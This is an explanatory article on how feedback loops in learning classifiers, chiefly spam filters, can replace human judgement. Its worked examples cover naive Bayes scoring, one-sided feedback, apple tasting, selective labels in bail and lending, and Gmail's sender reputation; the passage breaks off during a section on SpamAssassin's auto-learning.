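# Feedback loops in spam filters and other learning classifiers, and how they replace human judgement

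## What a learned filter is and how it takes over a human decision

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into the inbox or a spam folder. It is one kind of classifier, a program that assigns a case to a category: a message to spam or legitimate mail, a loan application to approval or refusal, an online post to publication or removal. The earliest filters applied rules that programmers or users wrote by hand. Later ones learn from messages that people have already sorted, and many are adaptive classifiers, meaning they keep learning from data gathered during use.

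An adaptive classifier's decisions affect the data its operators later use to train or judge it, which creates a feedback loop. A filter is meant to spare people the work of sorting, but this also leaves fewer human verdicts that could show where it errs. Police forces that send patrols where a program predicts crime, platforms that remove posts automatically, and companies that train one AI model on the ratings of another all create similar loops. Email is the easiest example to follow because the decision is small and the arithmetic is simple.

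### Learning from marked messages

Nobody has a formal test for spam. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a review of the field, gives the ordinary user's definition as "I know it when I see it". A filter therefore learns what counts as spam from people's verdicts. The verdict attached to a training example, here "spam" or "good", is its label. People usually supply the labels, although a machine can too.

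Naive Bayes is one of the simplest ways to learn from labels. It counts how many spam messages and how many good messages contain each word, and turns those counts into odds. Suppose a person has labelled 1,000 spam and 1,000 good messages. The counts for "money" below are Cormack's illustration, and the other two rows are invented.

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Good messages containing it | Odds of spam |
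|---|---|---|---|
| money | 100 | 5 | 20 to 1 |
| free | 150 | 30 | 5 to 1 |
| meeting | 10 | 80 | 1 to 8 |

Odds of 20 to 1 are the same as a probability of 20/21, or 0.952. To judge a message with several of these words, naive Bayes multiplies their odds. A message containing "free" and "money" gets 5 × 20 = 100 to 1, a probability of 0.990. Now suppose a colleague writes that there is free money left in the travel budget and that the team should settle it at the next meeting. All three words appear, the odds are 100 × 1/8 = 12.5 to 1, and the probability is 12.5/13.5, or 0.926. (Simple multiplication works here because the two piles are the same size. Otherwise the method starts from the ratio of spam to good messages and multiplies it, for each word, by the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in good mail.)

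The method is "naive" because it wrongly treats the words within each pile as independent of one another. In Cormack's example, "sildenafil" is far more likely to appear in a message that also contains "Viagra", so naive Bayes counts much the same evidence twice and produces a probability that is too extreme. The 0.926 is therefore better read as a score than as a true probability. Massey, Thomure and colleagues (2003), in *Learning Spam*, call the assumption "wrong, but surprisingly harmless in practice", since the filter only has to put messages on the correct side of a line.

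The threshold is the score above which the classifier acts. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter moves the colleague's message to the spam folder, which is a false positive, a legitimate case wrongly flagged. With a threshold of 0.999, that message reaches the inbox, but so does a spam message whose only telling words are "free" and "money", because its score of 0.990 is also below the threshold. This is a false negative, a bad case wrongly passed. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets through more spam, so where to put it depends on how much worse it is to lose a good message than to see a bad one. The same rule governs much larger decisions. In a discussion that covers lending, hiring and criminal justice, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes comparing a predicted score with a uniform threshold as the simplest form of automated decision.

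Retraining means updating the classifier with new labelled examples, which for naive Bayes only requires more counting. If the user finds the colleague's message in the spam folder and marks it as good, the good-mail counts for its three words rise to 6, 31 and 81. A second message with the same words then scores 0.909, which is still above 0.9, so it also goes to the spam folder. If the user marks that one as good too, a third scores 0.891 and arrives normally. Two people's filters could therefore start with identical counts and end up classifying this message differently because only one of them checked the spam folder.

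### Where the method came from

Researchers had used learning methods to sort documents before anyone applied them to junk mail. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) are usually credited with the first attempt to filter junk mail this way, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. They objected that hand-written rules required skilled users, who had to keep revising the rules as junk mail changed. They gave a naive Bayes classifier words, a few dozen typical phrases and some other clues, such as whether the message came from a university address. Because blocking good mail does much more harm than letting junk through, they set the threshold for junk at 99.9% probability.

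On a sample of stored mail, the best version of the filter caught 98.3% of the junk and misfiled no legitimate messages. But people had already deleted many of their legitimate messages before the researchers collected the mail, so the sample left out the kind that people read once and throw away. The team therefore ran a harder test. They trained the filter on 2,593 messages from one user's previous year and ran it on all 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news stories the user did not much care about. The researchers concluded that the filter was ready for commercial use, but one week of one user's mail is weak evidence for that, and three errors are too few to estimate what a typical user would lose.

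The programmer Paul Graham brought the method to a much wider public. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending about six months writing rules to recognise features of spam before trying word counts, which immediately worked better. He trained his filter on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each new message, it used the fifteen words that gave the strongest evidence either way to estimate the probability of spam, and it treated the message as spam if that probability was above 0.9. It also doubled the word counts from legitimate mail to reduce false positives. Graham reported that, on his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and produced no false positives. Massey and colleagues credit the essay with much of the later interest in the method among free software authors.

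Graham found that "ff0000", the code for bright red text, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, though no reader sorts mail by looking for that string. His filter reproduced his decisions using evidence he did not use, so its agreement with him on past messages does not guarantee that they would agree on a new kind of message.

### Four stages of replacement

A filter takes over from a person in four stages. A mailbox does not have to go through all of them, and different messages in one mailbox can be at different stages on the same day.

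| Stage | Who decides | Who supplies the next labels |
|---|---|---|
| Manual sorting | The person, for every message | The person |
| Suggestion | The person, after seeing the filter's verdict | The person |
| Correction | The filter, unless the person reverses it | The person for reported errors; for the rest, the filter or nobody |
| Unattended filtering | The filter | The filter, other people's reports, or nobody |

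People make mistakes when they sort mail by hand, and Cormack collects the few measurements of how often. One researcher carefully sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and classified 3 of them differently the second time. Hotmail users made errors on about 3% of a random selection of their own mail. Volunteers in an online exercise, who made 357,380 judgements on 92,186 messages, disagreed with one another about 10% of the time, though they were reading strangers' mail and had chosen to take part. Massey and colleagues guessed that their own false positive rate as readers was around a few per cent, close to that of their simple filters, and suggested that a good filter might outperform people at so repetitive a task. Their guess was informal, but it suggests that accuracy, as well as saving time, could be a reason to hand over the decision. Because people make these errors, the first labels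 a filter learns from already contain mistakes.

At the suggestion stage, the filter might mark a message as probable spam and leave it in the inbox. Cormack describes a partial version, an "unsure" folder that holds only the doubtful messages until the user classifies them. The person still decides, but only after seeing the filter's label, and people tend to accept an automated judgement even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias.

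Most people encounter a spam filter by correcting its mistakes. In the typical arrangement Cormack describes, the user reads the inbox regularly and the spam folder "irregularly (or never)", and reports errors if doing so is easy and seems likely to help. Graham proposed collecting labels through an everyday action, by giving users two delete buttons, one of which also marks the message as spam. All other mail would count as good, so the filter would get a label even when the user did nothing special. Research tests of the period assumed a more diligent user. In the 2005 spam trials at the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual evaluation of search and filtering systems, the simulated user noticed and corrected every error immediately. The 2006 trials allowed for delay. A filter that does well with the 2005 simulated user may do worse with a real one, and how much worse will depend on how much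 that person checks.

Filtering can become unattended without anyone choosing it. Graham observed that false positives become more dangerous as a filter improves, because users of a very good filter are more likely to ignore everything it catches. He did not measure this effect.

### The loop and how it goes wrong

The basic loop has the same steps whatever the classifier:

decide → record → retrain → decide again

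Retraining a classifier creates a feedback loop only if its decisions affect which cases get labels, what the labels say, or what arrives next. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out that if every case enters the training data whatever the classifier decided, the system merely has a memory. This would be true of a spam filter trained by a person who labelled all incoming mail without seeing its verdicts. In ordinary use there is a feedback loop because, as Cormack notes, the filter and its user affect each other's behaviour.

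The email industry uses "feedback loop" differently, to mean an arrangement in which a mailbox provider forwards its users' spam complaints to the sender, so that the sender can take those users off its list. One press of a "report spam" button may serve as both a complaint to the sender and a label for the filter. Some users press it only to unsubscribe, which gives the filter a spam label for a message they may not consider spam.

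The loop, as defined here, can go wrong in four ways. The colleague's message about the travel budget, which scored 0.926, can illustrate all four.

If the message sits unopened in the spam folder, nobody labels it, so the counts don't change and the next message like it scores 0.926 again. But if the filter lets a spam message through by mistake, the user sees it and can report it. This is called one-sided feedback, because the true answer comes back only for cases decided one way.

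Some filters add each message to the training data under the verdict they have just given it, a practice called self-training. The budget message then counts as spam, and the next one scores 0.933. Cormack considers self-training useful on the whole, because an accurate filter will label correctly far more often than not, but warns that a rare error can lead the filter to treat a whole kind of message wrongly. A naive Bayes filter can easily undo the damage by subtracting the message from its counts, but only if a user notices the error and reports it.

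Spammers can reword their messages to get past a filter. Adding the word "meeting" to a "free money" message that scores 0.990 brings it down to 0.926, and one more innocent word with the same odds brings it down to 0.61, low enough to reach the inbox easily. Graham expected learning filters to cope with this better than fixed rules, because they can learn to treat each new disguise as evidence of spam. That is plausible for misspelt words, but it works only as long as somebody labels the newly disguised messages.

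A user who has found nothing wrong in the spam folder for months can stop checking it. The filter then receives no corrections, so whoever runs it can't tell whether it is making errors. Less checking also makes the other faults harder to find, because people discover missing labels, labels the filter made itself, and new disguises by checking.

Pagan and colleagues offer a fuller vocabulary for feedback loops, which they derived from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time, and then checked against 24 papers. They sort loops by what the decision alters: who comes forward to be judged (a sampling loop), what those people are really like (an individual loop), what the classifier can measure about them (a feature loop), what happens to them afterwards (an outcome loop), or which examples reach the training data (an ML model loop, for machine learning). One-sided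 feedback is an ML model loop. The words a spammer adds create an adversarial feature loop, because they change how the message looks but it is still spam. Loops are not always harmful. In one of their simulations, of a system recommending online content, the classifier at first underestimated one group's interest, and a feature loop removed the error over time.

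## Why a filter seldom learns about the good mail it blocks

Spam filters usually get one-sided feedback because users correct mistakes in the inbox far more often than mistakes in the spam folder. The table shows which labels reach the filter.

| What the filter did | What the message was | What the user typically does | Label the filter receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered it | Spam | Sees it and may report it | "Spam", if reported |
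| Delivered it | Good | Reads it and does nothing | None, or "good" by assumption |
| Blocked it | Spam | Does nothing | None |
| Blocked it | Good | Does nothing, unless they check the folder | None, unless they check |

Blocked spam and blocked good mail therefore leave the same record, which is usually no record at all.

### What an unopened spam folder tells Google

*The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen's early account of how Google filtered Gmail, describes the effect on training data. The system relied heavily on users' reports, but many users reported rarely or never. The rest reported only errors, so the engineers had to choose which of the unreported messages to use as examples of spam and of good mail.

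Suppose a new spam campaign reaches 1,000 inboxes and 300 recipients report it. If the engineers count every unreported message as good, the training data will hold 300 copies labelled spam and 700 labelled good, and retraining will teach the filter to let the campaign through. Graham's proposal to treat all unreported mail as good has this weakness whenever users are less diligent than he was. Taylor and colleagues considered the problem worse for blocked mail, because "a large number of users hardly ever look in their spam folder". They chose better training examples using heuristics that they don't describe.

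Sorting the spam folder by score might encourage people to find and report errors. But Taylor and colleagues pointed out that spammers regularly test whether their messages get through, and that the order of the folder would help them work out how the filter scores each version.

In the same paper, Taylor and colleagues argue that users rarely feel the need to check the spam folder for errors, and that this demonstrates high precision, meaning that nearly everything the filter blocks really is spam. But users decide whether to check based on the errors they have noticed, and they don't notice errors in a folder they never open. Two users who never look may feel equally satisfied, even if one's filter blocks a single good message a year and the other's blocks fifty.

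People notice some errors in other ways, such as when a friend asks why they didn't reply or a password reset doesn't arrive. So if people rarely check their blocked mail, that is reasonable evidence that the filter seldom blocks mail they are waiting for. It is much weaker evidence about mail they don't expect, such as a first message from a new client.

A filter can also have high precision while blocking a lot of good mail, because spam is so common. If 900 of 1,000 messages are spam, and the filter blocks 890 of them plus 10 good messages, its precision is 890/900, or 98.9%, but it has blocked a tenth of the good mail.

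### How three unlucky messages can block a sender for good

Missing labels can also make a mistake permanent. Imagine a filter that estimates the share of each sender's mail that is spam as

(spam + 1) / (seen + 2)

where "seen" is the number of labelled messages from that sender. The extra 1 and 2 start every new sender at one half and prevent a single message from pushing the estimate to 0 or 1. The filter blocks any sender whose estimate is above 0.75. To keep things simple, suppose the user labels everything that reaches the inbox and never opens the spam folder.

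Now take a shop that sends some useful mail and some that the user considers spam, with a true spam share of 20%. If its first message is spam, the estimate rises to 2/3. After two spam messages it is exactly 0.75, which is still not enough for a block. After three it is 4/5, or 0.8, and the filter blocks the shop. The probability of three spam messages in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so this happens to about 80 of every 10,000 such senders. (A sender whose first three messages include a good one can still have a bad run later, but that adds only one or two more.)

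After the block, the filter receives no more labels, so its estimate stays at 0.8 indefinitely. If each of the 80 shops sends another 100 messages, the filter will block 8,000 messages, of which about 6,400 are good. Its records will not show this, because every label it has for those shops is "spam".

The opposite error corrects itself. A sender whose mail is 90% spam might happen to send three good messages first, which has a probability of 0.001. The estimate falls to 1/5, so the filter keeps delivering the sender's mail and collecting labels. Twelve spam messages in a row would bring the estimate to 13/17, or 0.76, and trigger a block. The occasional good message delays this, so the block takes 20 more messages on average, including 18 spam messages that the user has to put up with.

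This correction depends on the user reporting spam. If the user reports only half of it and the filter counts the rest as good, the estimate will settle near 0.45 and the filter will probably never block the sender.

The filter's estimate of the shop was reasonable, given that all three of the shop's messages were spam. But blocking the shop stopped the filter from collecting any evidence that could change the estimate.

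### Apple tasting and random acceptance

Computer scientists call this problem "apple tasting". David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long set out the model in a 2000 paper, and *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) restates and extends it. Apples arrive one at a time, and a learner must taste or discard each one. It makes a mistake if it tastes a rotten apple or discards a good one, but it can find out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. In spam filtering, delivering a message corresponds to tasting an apple, and blocking a message corresponds to discarding one.

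Start with a learner that receives the true answer after every message, and suppose it lets through at most S spam messages and blocks at most G good ones, however long it runs. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into a learner for one-sided feedback. Over T messages, the converted learner's expected number of mistakes is at most

S + 2√(T × G)

If S is 20 and G is 4, the original learner makes at most 24 mistakes. With one-sided feedback, the limit is 20 + 2√40,000 = 420 over 10,000 messages and 4,020 over a million. The limit keeps growing, but it falls from 4.2% to 0.4% of all mail. S enters the formula unchanged because the user sees spam that gets through. G is multiplied by T under the square root because the learner has to search for the good mail it has blocked.

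It searches by randomly delivering some of the messages it would otherwise block. In the original method, the probability of delivery falls over time. A simplified version with a constant probability p shows where the square root comes from. Random delivery lets through at most about pT extra spam messages. Each error that blocks good mail lasts until the learner happens to deliver one of the affected messages, which takes 1/p of them on average, so G such errors block at most G/p good messages on average. The sum pT + G/p is smallest when p = √(G/T), where it equals 2√(TG). In the example with 10,000 messages, p is 2%, and the learner accepts about 200 extra spam messages to limit the good messages it blocks to about 200.

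Helmbold and colleagues also proved that these extra mistakes are unavoidable in general. If every learner with full feedback makes either at least S mistakes by accepting or at least G by rejecting, then the expected number of mistakes for any learner with one-sided feedback is at least S/2 or √(TG)/4, whichever is smaller. The bound includes S because a learner can avoid the search if mistaken acceptances are few enough, by accepting everything until it has learned the rule.

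Random acceptance works well for the unlucky shop. If the filter delivers 5% of the mail it would otherwise block, each new message from the shop has a 4% chance of being both delivered and good. One such message lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 4/6, or 0.67, and lifts the block, which takes about 25 messages on average. But the filter applies the same 5% to real spammers, so a mailbox that receives 1,000 spam messages a week would get about 50 more of them in the inbox. Operators can reduce this extra spam by sending a random sample of blocked mail to paid reviewers instead.

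The guarantee rests on assumptions that email doesn't meet. In *Beyond Bandit Feedback in Online Multiclass Classification*, van der Hoeven, Fusco and Cesa-Bianchi point out that Helmbold and colleagues assumed a finite set of possible cases and labels that always follow one fixed rule. People change their minds about what is spam and sometimes press the wrong button. Van der Hoeven and colleagues propose an algorithm that needs neither assumption. It explores only when its best guess is a block, and its exploration rate shrinks with the square root of the number of such guesses so far. In their tests on synthetic data, it was competitive with existing methods.

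### Why some filters cope without random acceptance

A real filter may not need to accept mail at random. Sculley, in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), compared several learners on problems that included spam filtering for users who never check blocked mail. The perceptron, a simple and very old learning method, could perform very badly with one-sided feedback. The conversion Helmbold and colleagues had proposed helped, but it could use more labels than necessary. Without any modification, some learners that use a margin did significantly better than the converted ones.

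A perceptron gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a message, and compares the total with a threshold to decide whether to block the message. Its weights change only when feedback shows that a decision was wrong. With one-sided feedback, that happens only when spam reaches the inbox, so every correction makes the filter stricter, and it can end up blocking most of the good mail.

*Noise Tolerant Variants of the Perceptron Algorithm*, by Khardon and Wachman, describes adding a margin to the perceptron to make it more robust and accurate. A learner with a margin changes its weights after narrowly correct predictions as well as after mistakes. Suppose every weight starts at zero, the filter delivers any message scoring zero or more, and each update changes the weight of every word in the message by one. If the margin is also one, a good message that scores below one triggers an update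 even if the filter delivered it.

| Message | Perceptron | Perceptron with a margin |
|---|---|---|
| "budget meeting" (good) | Scores 0 and is delivered; no change | Scores 0 and is delivered; "budget" and "meeting" rise to 1 |
| "free money" (spam) | Scores 0 and is delivered; "free" and "money" fall to −1 | Scores 0 and is delivered; "free" and "money" fall to −1 |
| "budget money" (good) | Scores −1 and is blocked; no label | Scores 0 and is delivered; "budget" rises to 2 and "money" returns to 0 |

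The learner with a margin also learns from good mail that it delivered correctly, so its weights can move both ways. It learns most from messages close to the line between spam and good mail, whose labels are the most informative. Sculley calls this implicit active learning, meaning that the learner collects useful labels without deliberately asking for them. The strategy is still greedy, because the learner never delivers a message it believes to be spam. If it is wrong about a whole kind of message, it may never find out.

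### When a greedy learner stays wrong

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that this can happen. It studies learners that estimate a value for each case, such as the return on a loan, and accept the case if the estimate is above a cutoff. The penalty for a wrong decision is the distance between the true value and the cutoff, so refusing an excellent borrower is penalized more than refusing a borderline one. A greedy learner refits its model to all the labels it has and then follows its best estimate, without allowing for the labels it is missing.

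In their proof, one type of case makes up a tenth of the total and shares no features with the rest, so labels from other cases can't correct the learner's estimate of its value. Its true value is slightly above the cutoff. If chance puts the early estimate below the cutoff, the learner rejects this type from then on, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of cases.

Suppose a lender has made 25 loans to such a group, the returns have a standard deviation of 1, and the true average return is 0.1 above the cutoff. The lender's estimate of that average has a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2, so there is about a 31% chance that the estimate falls below the cutoff and the lender shuts out the whole group. Jiang and colleagues warn that this could systematically disadvantage minority borrowers.

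The problem is often milder for email, because different messages share words. A label for a delivered message changes the scores of similar messages that the filter would have blocked, which may explain why Sculley's learners worked without exploration. The filter that rated the shop could not learn this way, because it kept a separate record for each sender.

Jiang and colleagues propose adding an uncertainty bonus to each estimate and accepting the case if the total is above the cutoff. The bonus is large for cases unlike any the learner has labels for, and it shrinks as labelled cases of a similar kind accumulate. For a group that shares no features with the others, it is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled cases in the group. If the lender's estimate for the group was 0.1 below the cutoff, a bonus of 1/√25, or 0.2, would mean the lender kept lending to it. Unlike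 random acceptance, this method gives much more leeway to a sender with three spam messages out of three than to one with 3,000 out of 3,000.

The adaptive method also has a better guarantee than accepting everyone for a trial period and then fixing the rule. Under Jiang and colleagues' bounds, cutting the average loss to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many cases with the trial-period method and about 100 times as many with the adaptive method.

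The tests of the method used ten public datasets, none of them email. Each learner started with labels for 5% of the cases and then received a label only when it accepted a case. The table gives the total loss for a linear model, with the cutoff set so that half the cases fell below it.

| Dataset | Greedy | Random acceptance | Same bonus for every case | Bonus for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
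| Income (Adult) | 239.45 | 211.74 | 162.31 | 144.92 |
| Bank marketing | 164.23 | 117.86 | 86.26 | 74.64 |
| German credit | 14.70 | 14.12 | 10.52 | 9.63 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 41.56 | 36.93 | 28.12 | 26.01 |
| Eye state from brain signals | 256.47 | 175.80 | 96.85 | 119.70 |

Including results at a second, higher cutoff, the uncertainty bonus gave the lowest loss in 18 of the 20 comparisons with linear models and 15 of the 20 with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. On the bank data with logistic regression, though, the adaptive learner did about as well as the greedy one, with a loss of 23.23 against 23.22. Giving every case the same bonus, and shrinking it over time, produced much of the improvement in the table, so being lenient early on may matter more than measuring uncertainty precisely. Jiang and colleagues tuned every method except the greedy one to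 its best setting on each dataset, which an operator starting from scratch couldn't do.

Newer theory helps explain which problems need exploration. Raman and colleagues show that when labels follow a fixed rule, the number of mistakes under one-sided feedback can stay constant, grow with √T or grow with T, where T is the number of messages, depending on the set of possible rules. With full feedback, it can only stay constant or grow with T. If a filter knows that exactly one sender is a spammer, it can deliver everything until that sender appears and make only one mistake. If instead exactly one sender is legitimate, a filter with full feedback still makes at most one mistake, but a filter with one-sided feedback has to keep testing blocked senders to find the good one, and its mistakes grow with √T.

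When labels are noisy, Raman and colleagues find that the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule is also roughly √T, ignoring a logarithmic factor. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that learning is possible without random choices, although the worst-case number of mistakes can be higher.

*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order of the cases, as a company can when it decides which applicants to interview first. This adds a fourth possibility, in which the number of mistakes grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. Choosing the order wouldn't help find the one legitimate sender, because testing one sender gives almost no information about the others. A filter also can't choose which message arrives next, though it could choose the order when sorting a backlog.

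### Missing outcomes in bail and lending

Courts have a similar problem. A court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that the defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of all defendants. This makes it hard to train a program to predict who will fail to appear, and to test whether it would do better than the judge. If the program recommends releasing someone the judge detained, there is no outcome to check the recommendation against.

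Other people's choices can also keep an outcome from being known. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a judge sets bail and the defendant then pays it or doesn't, so whether the outcome becomes known can depend on how much money the defendant has. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it approves the loan and the applicant accepts the terms.

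Lakkaraju and colleagues partly got around the missing outcomes with a method they call contraction, which relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random and on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. The program removes the 10 defendants it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. The remaining 80 all have known outcomes, so the researchers can compare their failure rate with that of the strict judge's 80. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) summarises their finding that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. The method gives no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains.

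Judges also see things that the data doesn't record, a problem the simple spam example doesn't have. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but the judge notices that 50 of them have family in court and releases only those. If 10% of the released group fail to appear and 50% of the others would have, the recorded risk is 10%, but the true risk for all 100 is 30%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) argues that ignoring such private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading tests.

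A common correction gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. It works only if every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption often fails in court, for example when the law makes some defendants ineligible for bail. The paper suggests using expert judgement to fill in some of the missing labels where experts consistently agree, but this also carries over any mistake the experts share.

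Without such assumptions, researchers can often give only a range. If a court releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them fail to appear, then between 16% and 36% would have failed to appear had all 100 been released, depending on the other 20. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for the harder question of how accurate and fair an algorithm could be. It reaches exact answers only by assuming that every kind of defendant has some chance of release and that judges' decisions don't depend on relevant information missing from the data.

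A spam filter with a fixed threshold breaks the first of these assumptions, because a message that scores above the threshold has no chance of reaching the inbox. Reweighting the delivered mail can't make up for the missing messages. If the filter instead delivers a random 1% of the messages it would have blocked, its operator can count each one as 100 and estimate how much good mail is among the rest.

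## What happens when a filter trains on its own verdicts

Reviewing a sample of blocked mail takes time, so many filters instead fill the gap in their records by training on their own verdicts. The resulting wrong labels do little harm if they are scattered over unrelated messages. They do much more if they all concern the same kind of message, because each one makes the filter more likely to mislabel the next message of that kind.

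The colleague's message about free money in the travel budget scored 0.926, above the spam threshold of 0.9. Suppose 100 messages like it arrive over a year and the filter adds each one to its spam pile. It also adds 100 unrelated good messages to its good pile, so the piles stay equal in size. The word "meeting" used to appear in 10 spam messages and 80 good ones. It now appears in 110 and 80, so it has become slight evidence of spam.

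| Telling words in the message | Score before | Score after 100 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| free, money, meeting | 0.926 | 0.998 |
| free, meeting | 0.385 | 0.920 |

A year ago, the filter scored a note asking "Are you free for a meeting?" far below the spam threshold, and now it sends that note to the spam folder. It also scores the budget message much higher than before, although nobody has supplied any evidence about that message.

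The usual precaution is to learn only from verdicts with very high scores. With a minimum of 0.99, the filter would not have trained on the budget message. But naive Bayes scores tend to be too extreme, so some of the filter's errors pass any minimum. A charity's email about a raffle, whose only telling words are "free" and "money", scores 0.9901, so the filter trains on it as spam.

### Gmail's sender reputation

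Google built this kind of learning into Gmail. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes giving each sending domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) a reputation based on "a simple formula", and using it to classify the domain's later mail. Taylor and colleagues explained a year later that the statistics behind a reputation combined the filter's automatic verdicts on earlier messages with users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Mail from sources with a very low reputation went straight to spam.

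Metro (2007), in *Gmail's spam filtering*, summarised Taylor's paper for a mailing list and used cutoffs of 5% and 80% as illustrations. Gmail would block everything from a sender whose reputation was below 5%, deliver everything from a sender above 80%, and leave the rest to a filter that looked at the content. Google's real formula and cutoffs may have differed, but a simple version shows how the loop behaves:

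r = good / (good + spam)

Here "good" and "spam" are the numbers of a sender's messages that received each verdict. Suppose all of a sender's mail is legitimate, nobody clicks either button, and the content filter has judged the first 1,000 messages. What happens next depends on how many it got wrong.

| Share of the good mail that the content filter flags | Reputation after 1,000 messages | Treatment from then on | Long-run reputation |
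|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.85 | Gmail delivers everything | 1 |
| 30% | 0.70 | The content filter keeps deciding | About 0.70 |
| 97% | 0.03 | Gmail blocks everything | 0 |

In the last row, Gmail blocks the next 1,000 messages without consulting the content filter and counts them all as spam, so the reputation falls to 30/2,000, or 0.015. After 10,000 messages it is 0.003. The content filter was wrong about 97% of this sender's mail, and the whole system is now wrong about all of it. The same loop helps the sender in the top row, who stops losing mail once Gmail delivers everything. The sender in the middle row keeps losing three messages in ten. A sender just inside the cutoff, with 19% of its mail flagged, ends up losing nothing, while one with 21% flagged keeps losing about a fifth.

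Taylor and colleagues write that reputations could change very quickly in some circumstances, so Google may have given recent mail more weight. In this model, more weight on recent mail would change how fast a sender reaches its long-run reputation, but that reputation would stay about the same.

Users can end a block by rescuing messages from the spam folder. Assume that a click on "Not Spam" changes a message's verdict to good. Users then have to rescue more than 5% of a blocked sender's new mail to end the block. If they rescue 4%, the reputation settles at 0.04 and the block never ends. If they rescue 6%, the sender with 30 good verdicts in its first 1,000 messages needs 2,000 more blocked messages, 120 of them rescued, to raise its reputation to 150/3,000, or 0.05. The content filter then takes over again and still flags 97% of the mail, so the reputation settles near 0.09. Users would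 have to rescue about four fifths of the sender's mail in their spam folders for it to get automatic delivery.

In the other direction, a spammer whose mail is delivered automatically loses that status only if users report more than 20% of the messages. This threshold is higher, but people see this mail in their inboxes, so they can report it.

Taylor thought users' behaviour showed that the blocks were right. *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007), a blog post by the creator of Gmail, quotes Taylor's explanation that spammy domains clustered around a reputation of zero, and that Google knew they were spammy because "if our users disagreed with us, they would unmark spam". In the model, though, the legitimate sender with 97% of its mail flagged also ends up at zero, because too few of the users who disagree open the spam folder. If one user in ten checked it and rescued half of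 the sender's messages there, the rescue rate would be exactly 5%, and the reputation would creep towards the cutoff without ever passing it. Most domains near zero were surely real spammers, since a content filter rarely gets nearly all of a legitimate sender's mail wrong, but the cluster would look the same with a few innocent senders in it.

The scores for good senders suggest that user reports did affect the results. Buchheit quotes Taylor as saying that most legitimate domains scored between 90 and 100, with eBay at 98.2. If the automatic verdicts were the only input, the model would push all of these scores to 100.

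According to Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006), the email marketing firm Lyris subscribed to large numbers of legitimate newsletters and counted how many missed the inbox. Gmail misfiled 44% of them in one quarter and 2.97% in the next, while Hotmail's figure fell from 23% to 18.2%. The report doesn't explain why Gmail's rate fell so much. Lyris had a commercial interest in the subject, but it knew that every newsletter was legitimate because it had signed up for them. Google's own counts would have recorded the misfiled newsletters as spam unless users moved them out of the spam folder.

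In a 2007 mailing-list discussion, *Perils of reputation*, one participant described what he took to be standard practice, which was to score each message, label it "spam" or "ham" (good mail) based on the score, and count the labels. The count doesn't record how close each message was to the threshold, so one that barely crosses it counts as much against its sender as an obvious fraud. Another participant had suggested keeping the average score and the spread of scores instead.

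Google kept the basic design for a long time. By 2019 it had extended reputation to many more features and added more machine learning, but Brandon Long, writing from a Google address in *A Zero Spam Mail System* (2019), thought Taylor would still recognise the system. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists domain characteristics among the signals and calls user feedback "key to this filtering process".

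Users can't rescue mail that is rejected before it reaches a spam folder. In *Unable to email anyone from my primary domain name*, Murenin (2019) describes sending nightly system logs from his domain to his own Gmail account. The logs contained dozens of domain names, and Gmail labelled most of the messages as containing malicious links. Some weeks later, Gmail was rejecting at least 95% of all mail from the domain, including a reply to a business contact, with an error message that included the phrase "very low reputation". In the terms of the model, his rescue rate had dropped to zero. The same messages got through when he sent them from another of his domains, which is good evidence that the reputation was causing the rejections. Murenin inferred, but did not show, that the logs had caused the low reputation. Google's tool for checking a domain's standing showed him only blank pages, apparently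 because he sent too little mail.

### Taking labels from other evidence

A filter can reduce the danger by getting its training labels from something other than the classifier it is training. SpamAssassin, a free filter, adds up points from many separate tests. Some check the header, which records where a message came from and how it travelled, and others check the body. The Bayesian tests are based on the verdict of a classifier that learns from examples, and an auto-learning feature gives that classifier new examples during normal use.

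By default, a message that scores above 12 becomes a spam example and one that scores below 0.1 becomes a good example. For this purpose SpamAssassin leaves out the points from the Bayesian tests, along with any from the user's own settings. It also requires at least 3 points from the header and 3 from the body before it learns a message as spam. The table applies these rules to four messages with invented points. (In practice SpamAssassin may also give the remaining tests different values when it learns.)

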